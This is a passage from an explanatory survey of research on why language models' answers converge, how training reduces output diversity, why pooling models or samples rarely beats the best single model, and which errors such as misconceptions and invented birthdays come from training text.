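Asking several companies' models restores little of the missing variety, because their answers to open-ended requests are also similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 such requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

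For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than this. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

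Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. People have used this image since antiquity, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models have lost variety or are faithfully reproducing a cliché. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

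### How a taste for the familiar narrows answers

A small preference among annotators could produce this narrowing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of RLHF as

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z.

This is the formula from the five-voter example, with 1/β in place of k, so a small β means strong optimisation. The reward model's score is r, and dividing by the total, Z, makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

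This formula doesn't narrow the range of answers by itself. Suppose a base model, when asked for a joke about coffee, tells one of three equally funny jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the reward model gives them equal scores, the formula multiplies all three probabilities by the same number. Dividing by Z cancels this out, so the probabilities don't change.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the scores won't be equal, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and use the base model's own probability p as a measure of how typical an answer is. The score then has two parts:

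r = true quality + α ln p,

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting the second part into the formula multiplies each old probability by e^(α ln p / β), which is the same as p^(α/β). For answers of equal quality, the result is

new probability = p^(1 + α/β) / Z.

Any positive bias therefore raises the base probabilities to a power above one. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total of 0.16 gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. The first joke's share has risen from 50% to about 78%, although nobody found it funnier. Setting the temperature to one third would change the shares in the same way, but here training has built the change into the model.

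To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA collection in which annotators had rated correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. They tested whether annotators had rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

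These figures don't give the power for a real chatbot, because the estimate used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, which would give annotators a good reason to prefer it. The formula can only amplify what a base model already favours, so it doesn't easily explain the lighthouse keepers called Elias, who were rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text.

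### Where training loses the variety

If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every training stage. The researchers generated 16 answers to each request across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

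| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from training on supervised examples, before any training on comparisons of answers. Two other models had written the examples for the Think version, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this narrow source explains the size of the drop. Hiding the written reasoning didn't restore the variety.

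Zhang and colleagues' own data show a similar pattern. They measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, another openly documented model, at each stage. Variety was 45.4% before post-training, 20.8% after the supervised stage and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, as the theory predicts, but the supervised stage had already removed more than twice as much as preference training did.

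Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also blame narrow supervised examples. In two families of models, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true after post-training. The researchers attribute this to larger models fitting the narrow examples more closely. In their experiments, adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. However, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models vary more than the data they should match, and supervised training can correct either too much or too little variety.

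Some of the loss of diversity is an improvement. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to describe it, but nobody wants the model to repeat it in half of its answers. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this kind of loss from the rest by counting only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so little of it came from dropping errors. On a test of simple programming, only 38% remained.

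Questions of value have few wrong answers to remove, yet the Think version lost 78% of its diversity on requests from the PRISM dataset. For the man deciding about the PSA test, a model improves when it stops giving wrong figures for the risk of impotence, but if it always weighs that risk in the same way, it leaves out a real disagreement among people about how much the risk matters.

### Asking for several answers at once

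Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that if a model gives its most typical reply, a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities produces a varied set.

In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary requests. With Tulu 3, it preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. In simulated conversations where one speaker asks another to donate to a children's charity, it also brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants.

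Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers, whether or not the model also states probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 when the model had told them one at a time, 2.93 when it had told five together, and 3.01 when it had also stated probabilities. Stating probabilities made more difference for poems, where the corresponding ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did no better than a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes did worse. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78%.

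Other changes to the request have mixed effects. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in several ways, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The strongest versions cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when they banned the character names that models overuse, the models began to overuse other names. Asking instead for several sets of names with probabilities cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. So post-trained models can still produce more variety than users see when they ask ordinary questions.

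### Counting distinct claims

For someone who uses a chatbot to learn about the world, variety in its claims matters more than variety in its jokes and metaphors. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims 27 systems make about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They gave each system 200 differently worded requests per topic, then used software to split the replies into 70 million claims and group those that meant the same thing.

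A simple count of the groups would treat a claim that appears once like a claim that appears in every reply. The researchers therefore calculated an effective number of claims,

e^H, where H = −(sum of p ln p over all claims)

and p is a claim's share of the total. If every claim is equally common, this equals the ordinary count. For the three jokes, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give an effective number of 2.8, and shares of 78%, 17% and 5% give 1.9. All three jokes are still possible after the sharpening, but the model behaves as if it knew fewer than two.

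By this measure, GPT-5 was the most varied model, averaging 2,621 claims per topic. The first 40 pages of a Google search for the topic contained at least 3,110, or 19% more. Newer models were generally more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 improved most over their predecessors. None of the 27 systems is from 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

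Larger models made fewer distinct claims than smaller ones, in line with Springer and colleagues' findings on stories. Giving a model passages from search results substantially increased the number. The measure doesn't assess whether the additional claims are true or useful, so a higher score isn't always better.

Wright and colleagues also compared answers in English about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, to see whose knowledge the claims came from. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and there was no significant difference for the other three. A user who asks in English about an event in another country may therefore get the account that English speakers give and miss what people there have written.

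Models' answers can all be correct and still cover a very narrow range. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. This does no harm to a student who needs one proof, but if thirty students in a class each ask a chatbot, they may all learn the same one.

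### When models learn from model-written text

Narrow answers can also affect later models, because developers now train on text that other models wrote. Suppose a second model learned only from the joke-telling model's answers, with shares of 78%, 17% and 5%, and post-training cubed the probabilities again. The shares would become about 99%, 1% and 0.03%. If half of the second model's training text had the original human shares, the shares would be about 95%, 5% and 1%, so human text slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it.

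Rare material can also vanish by chance, without any bias. If 1% of a model's answers express a certain view and the next model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains it. If none does, the next model can't learn the view from those answers, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which rare content gradually disappeared in this way over repeated rounds of training. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the loss is smaller when the models differ from one another.

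Developers rarely train only on a previous model's output, and the effect on diversity depends on how varied the model-written text is. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from two models. Its developers then used Think as the starting point for the Instruct version, which they trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, although models had also written many of the new examples.

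To test the effect on ability, Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths problems, had a third model solve them, and trained smaller models on the problems and solutions. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Their average fell to 30.6% when the problems came from ordinary requests and rose to 37.5% when they came from the most effective form of Verbalized Sampling.

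## When does pooling many judgements make a model more accurate than the people it learned from?

When training narrows the range of a model's answers, its accuracy can improve if most of the lost answers were wrong. Pooling could even make the model more accurate than any of the people it learned from. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a group that votes will do better than its members, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem.

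### The jury theorem

Suppose several judges choose between two answers, and each has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority of three judges is more likely to be right than a single judge, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

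The same arithmetic can make the group less accurate than its members. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, because pooling strengthens whichever way the judges lean. Independence matters just as much. If 101 doctors all took their view of the PSA test from one review article, and that article has a 60% chance of being right, their majority also has a 60% chance, because they are all right or all wrong together.

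### How correlation shrinks a crowd

Most real groups fall between these extremes. Suppose that n people estimate a number, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

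Independent errors would give σ²/n, so the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a hundred people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
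| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If everyone overestimates by 20%, the average is also 20% too high. Studies of language models usually calculate how errors correlate across many questions, so two models that err in the same direction on the same questions count as having correlated errors.

### Weak chess players, a stronger model

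Chess is a good test of whether a model can outplay the people it learned from, because ratings measure skill. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small models, with about 50 million weights each, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The training data included the moves and results, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

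The researchers rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The models surpassed those players only at low temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. At a temperature of 1, an ideal model plays each move as often as the players it learned from, so its expected result in any position is the average of theirs and can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near zero, the model plays the most common move instead, which removes mistakes that only a few players make.

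The most common answer to a question can be right even when most people don't know the answer. Suppose ten authors each know a different one of ten subjects, and on the other nine they guess at random among ten possible answers. On any question, the one author who knows the subject contributes 10% of the answers, all correct, and a tenth of the other authors' guesses are also correct. The right answer therefore gets 19% of the total, and each wrong answer gets 9%. Each author is right on 19% of questions overall, and so is a model that reproduces their answers at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the most common answer, which is right every time. But if the nine authors who don't know the subject shared one misconception, that wrong answer would get 90% and the model would always repeat it.

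In the chess experiment, low temperature improved the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder differently.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too uniform. In positions that occurred more than a hundred times, moves varied less in their games than in the other two sets. The researchers argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If players rated 1500 all overlook the same idea, pooling their moves can't supply it. The three sets of games also differed in skill, so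 the experiment can't fully separate this explanation from others.

The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that the models made fewer random errors, but not that they became more accurate than the people who wrote Wikipedia. The researchers caution that removing errors isn't evidence of new solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

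Written text differs from these games because people often write about what they know, which helps the model. The theory assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If the ten authors wrote only on their own subjects, a model could be right about all ten subjects without any vote. A chatbot that knows more medicine than a lawyer and more law than a doctor has broader knowledge than either, but it may not be more accurate than the best source on any single question.

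### A crowd of answers from one model

A user can also try to get the benefit of a crowd by asking one model the same question many times. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested this on ten models with estimation questions, such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They took 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, then compared the median with the mean, the most common answer and a single answer at a temperature of zero. They measured error as the distance from the true number divided by that number, so an error of 0.5 means the guess was off by half the true number. The table shows the average error over 15 questions about filling containers.

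| Source of the guesses | Median | Most common | Mean | Temperature of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median was the best or joint best method in nearly every test, including forecasts of economic figures and of the 2024 American presidential election. Much of its advantage on the container questions came from ignoring absurd guesses, which can badly distort a mean. GPT-4 made fewer absurd guesses and gained almost nothing from the median. Its error of 1.00 is large, since guessing zero marbles would score the same.

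In the election forecasts, even the medians were too favourable to the Democrats overall, because 30 answers from a model with a political lean all share that lean. The median helped less consistently in a smaller test on the 2025 German election.

Repetition helped even less on yes-or-no questions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 25 answers per question from each of five openly available models at each of two temperatures. The four sets of questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. No way of combining the answers consistently improved accuracy.

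| Questions | Single answers, range across models | Majority of 25, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (facts) | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 49–53% | 45–54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 10–28% | 9–29% |

On BoolQ, one of the models was right 74% of the time, and the majority of 25 of its answers was right 80% of the time. Under the jury theorem, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time if the model had a 74% chance of being right on every question. The software does draw each answer independently, but the model's chance of being right varies greatly between questions, so voting helps much less. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on three quarters of questions and 5% of the time on the rest averages 72.5%. Voting makes it almost certainly right on the first group and almost certainly wrong on the second, so its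 accuracy rises only to about 75%.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so more randomness didn't produce different opinions. The results from Humanity's Last Exam need some caution, because the test used only 35 of its questions and the exam's makers had selected questions that leading models got wrong.

### Crowds of different models

Models from different companies should make a better crowd if their errors differ. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* with twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They asked each model three times for the probability of each of 31 events in a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, and took the median of all the forecasts for each event. The tournament also had 925 human forecasters.

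The measure used for forecasts of this kind is usually the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would get 0.25. The crowd of models scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that could easily be chance. However, GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. With 31 questions, its lead over most of the other models could also be chance, but there is no sign that the crowd improved on its best member. The models also shared a bias towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, although only 45% of the events happened.

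Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 newer models 254 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Many of these events had happened before the models' training data ended, so a model might have remembered the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of such questions and 44% of the later ones. For the main test, Douven therefore used 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended.

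On these questions the plain average of the models scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. Douven also trained two programs on 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model. They scored 0.241 and 0.264, better than every individual model. The more accurate program gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly favoured the most accurate models. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

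Differences between models can therefore be useful, but this program needed past questions with known answers to find them. Its score was only slightly better than 0.25, and it beat the plain average on 46 of the 94 questions, so a few large improvements produced most of the gain.

People did much better than the models on the 208 questions in the main set. The models' average scored 0.266, while Manifold's prices from August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, scored 0.132 (lower is better). Douven attributes the difference from the earlier study to the use of a different kind of human crowd. The tournament forecasts were closer to a poll, whereas traders who knew a subject could bet repeatedly and respond to one another. Their bets weren't independent, but each trader could bring new information to the price.

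Models can also pool their judgements by discussing them. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room and asked them to reach a consensus. One task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar. The groups' estimates had an average error of 0.164, on a scale based on squared logarithms, compared with 0.195 for the average of the three models' first guesses. Letting the models see one another's numbers without discussion also reduced the error, but by less.

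Discussion also improved forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup and judgements of research papers, which were measured against human reviewers' decisions. The football forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from betting market prices, although the models had no information about the past year's results or injuries. With only 44 events, 35 of which the favourite won, this test could easily have missed a real difference.

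Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. This fits Shao's card puzzle experiment, in which copies of a DeepSeek model often agreed on a wrong answer. Even mixed groups didn't always beat their best member. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups after discussion on the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the papers task. A user who doesn't know which model is best for a task may still do well with a mixed group.

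### Why different models make the same mistakes

Pooling answers from different models helps less than expected, largely because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

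Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, while independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. Across three sets of questions, panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favours people, because the correct answers were defined by a human majority, but it indicates that the difficulty of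 the questions doesn't explain all of the models' agreement.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 competition maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted by a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations. A vote cannot recover a right answer that no model gave, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy.

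A majority vote can also reject a right answer that some models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

One method can find the correct answer in a human crowd even when only a minority knows it. It asks people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 80% of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% of people to agree. The 20% who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect 80% of people to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 92%, above its actual 80%, so the method correctly rejects it.

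Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried this method on their five models, and it didn't help consistently. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of its recommendation was right 80% of the time. The method needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the majority will be wrong, which rarely happened with these models. They predicted one another's answers much better than they judged whether an answer was true. The share of models they predicted would say "yes" was close to the actual share, while their stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Predicting other models may be easy because they are so similar, so a model can often be right by assuming the others will answer as it does.

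Models can also answer alike for reasons other than common knowledge and common misconceptions. In another experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score corrects for any general preference a model has for one letter, so these models must have responded to the strings themselves in similar ways. The researchers attribute this to similar designs and training. These shared habits make it harder to assume that models err independently, though the experiment doesn't show that they cause shared errors on real questions.

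### Authors, samples and models as crowds

Human authors come closest to the crowd that Condorcet described, but they are still far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At those levels, pooling the judgements of even an unlimited number of people would be only as accurate as pooling those of three to ten independent people. Web authors are probably less independent on many subjects, since they read and copy one another, and training gives weight to passages rather than people.

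Pooling should therefore help most where many people faced the same problem independently and their mistakes have no common pattern. It should help more with thousands of programmers' reports of how they fixed the same software fault than with thousands of health websites that rewrote one press release. Krestnikov's small models showed a similar contrast between random and consistent errors.

Sampling the same model repeatedly does not add judgements from more people. Combining the samples can remove the randomness from drawing each answer, which helps if the model's guesses fall on both sides of the truth. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes that answer more certain to come out as the most common.

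Combining models from different companies adds some new information, but far less than combining the same number of independent models would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Choosing models from different families doesn't eliminate shared errors either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models, using each model's internal activity to infer whether it treated a claim as true. With one inference method, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another method it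 was slightly higher.

A man who asks three chatbots about the PSA test and gets the same answer has therefore learned little more than he would have from asking one. He would learn more if they disagreed. Kohli's nine models were wrong 9% of the time when they were unanimous, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. The majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model disagreed.

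## Which errors come from the text that models learn from?

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, and one likely reason is that they learned from much of the same text. If a model's answers summarise that text, its errors should be partly predictable. The model should repeat misconceptions that are common in the text. It has little to summarise on subjects that few people have written about, and any single answer on a disputed subject leaves out part of what people think. Other kinds of error are evidence against the idea that the model's answers summarise the text.

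### Misconceptions that many people share

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it replied that you may develop arthritis. They call such a reply an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the training text. A model that fits its training text more closely should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

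The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with web access answered 94% truthfully. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" qualified. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Vague answers helped the small models' scores somewhat, but larger models also did worse when they had to choose between fixed answers. Larger models did better on questions that had the same form but no misconception behind them, so the form of the questions alone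 doesn't explain the decline.

For more than half of the test, Lin and colleagues dropped any question that GPT-3 consistently got right, and they used what they learned to write the rest. The 58% therefore does not show how often models err on everyday questions. They also didn't count how much training text supported each false answer. Some of the false answers reflect things that people often write without believing them. For example, GPT-3 said that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

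Most of these results describe models without the post-training that chatbots now receive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. Post-training does this partly by adding other people's judgement. For example, an annotator might look up knuckle-cracking and reject the answer that it causes arthritis.

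A finished chatbot should therefore repeat a popular error mainly where the people who trained it share the error or fail to notice it. TruthfulQA is poorly suited to finding such cases because it could include only misconceptions that somebody had already corrected, often in a source such as Wikipedia. If patients, journalists and annotators all assumed that finding a cancer early always helps, a chatbot could still say so to the man who asks about the PSA test.

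Some patterns in human text do harm without being false. Philip Resnik argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) that harmful biases inevitably follow from the way these models are designed. Training rewards a model for learning any regularity that helps it predict text, whether it is part of a word's meaning, a fact about the world or a prejudice. Texts about nurses, for example, mention hospitals, usually call the nurse "she", and sometimes treat nursing as unsuitable for a man. Resnik concludes that developers can't properly address bias without rethinking the models' basic design.

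The argument is most convincing for base models. Later training can override proportions that a model learned from text, as it did with the names in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether this training removes a prejudice or only stops the model from expressing it.

### Obscure and disputed subjects

Waldo and Boussard, in *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024), use a version of the summary reading to predict when chatbots will be wrong. They regard chatbots as the next step after crowdsourcing sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, because a chatbot gives the most common response in everyone's questions and answers. They think this usually works because people mostly use language to describe the world accurately. The model completes "grass is" with "green" because that word usually comes next, whatever colour the grass actually is. This is one reason some critics call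 models indifferent to truth. Waldo and Boussard therefore expected chatbots to do well on subjects with plenty of text and general agreement, and worse on obscure or controversial ones.

Researchers put five requests to Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini every week for about a month in the spring of 2024. In the most obscure request, they asked for two papers on ferroelectric polarization, an electrical property of some materials. All four chatbots formatted the citations correctly but rarely got all the details right. ChatGPT-3.5 at first named the authors as "John Doe" and "Jane Smith". After a couple of weeks it named real materials scientists who had not written the papers. ChatGPT-4 was sometimes right, but it and Gemini also credited real groups of co-authors with papers by other people.

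Uncommon quotations from Barack Obama caused fewer problems. Both versions of ChatGPT consistently gave accurate ones, while Llama's were mostly inaccurate. Gemini gave an answer in only one of the weeks, and it wrongly attributed a remark by the comedian Craig Ferguson to Obama. The better results fit the prediction, because far more people have written about Obama than about ferroelectric materials.

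The requests on controversial subjects are a much weaker test. One was to describe climate change in three words, and another was to complete the sentence "Israelis are ...". Neither has a correct answer. ChatGPT-4 once included "solvable" in its description of climate change, which Waldo and Boussard say some scientists could dispute. The last request was to explain how the writings of Tolstoy and Dostoevsky inform Vladimir Putin's justifications for invading Ukraine. In most of its replies, Gemini only suggested a Google search.

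Waldo and Boussard conclude that their findings support the hypothesis. But they give no counts of right and wrong answers, and none of the five requests concerned a well-known, settled subject for comparison. The companies were also changing most of the chatbots during the month. The experiment gives some reason to expect errors on obscure subjects but hardly any evidence about disputed ones.

Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of models with opinion polls is more informative about disputed subjects, because one model gave nearly all its probability to a single answer even where Americans were divided. The mistake in such cases is often an omission, since a chatbot can report the majority view correctly without telling users how many people disagree.

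### Why a base model invents birthdays

A mathematical argument supports the prediction about obscure subjects more firmly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. If one birthday statement were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer gave that person's birthday. The next birthday statement anyone writes is in almost the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns a person whose birthday the model has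 never seen. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

The model has nevertheless learned that a date usually follows a question about a birthday. If it gives a date for a person it has never read about, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should therefore get birthdays wrong at least about 20% of the time. Their exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

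error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of statements that give a fact no other statement gives, w is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the total number of statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/w, it is the difference between their total probability in the model and how often they occur in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the two figures differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the average penalty.

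With an s of 20%, a w of 364 and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% for a hundred million statements, but only 7.7% for a million. The simple rule of "at least 20%" therefore holds only approximately, and only for very large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so the minimum is not far below what a model can achieve.

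The proof depends on several other conditions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Each question must have only one correct answer, apart from "I don't know", and only one way to write it. Users must ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The proof also assumes that the text contains no errors, although Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make models worse.

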